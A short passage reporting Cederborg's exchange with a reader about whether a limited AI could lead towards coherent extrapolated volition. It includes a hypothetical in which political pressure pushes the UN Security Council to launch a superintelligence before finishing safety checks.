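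Cederborg answered that an AI of this kind could be a step towards CEV rather than an alternative to it. The Arbital page itself assumes people would first build a more limited AI, use it to escape immediate danger, and attempt CEV later. The reader agreed with nearly all of this but thought a pause in AI development, which Cederborg had mentioned as another route to CEV, was too unlikely to consider. In a further reply, Cederborg argued that before people could ask the limited AI to work out what humanity wants, somebody would have to tell it how to deal with people who disagree, including about how to settle disagreements.

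A limited AI might give people more time to study these problems, but political pressure could shorten that time. Cederborg imagines that the United Nations Security Council controls the AI, and that its five permanent members, each of which has a veto, have agreed on a design for a superintelligence but want to check it for hidden flaws. A new political movement opposed to the design then starts to gain support in one of the five countries. If the movement took power, it could block the launch, perhaps permanently. The governments that want the superintelligence would therefore have a reason to launch it before the movement could win, without finishing the checks.
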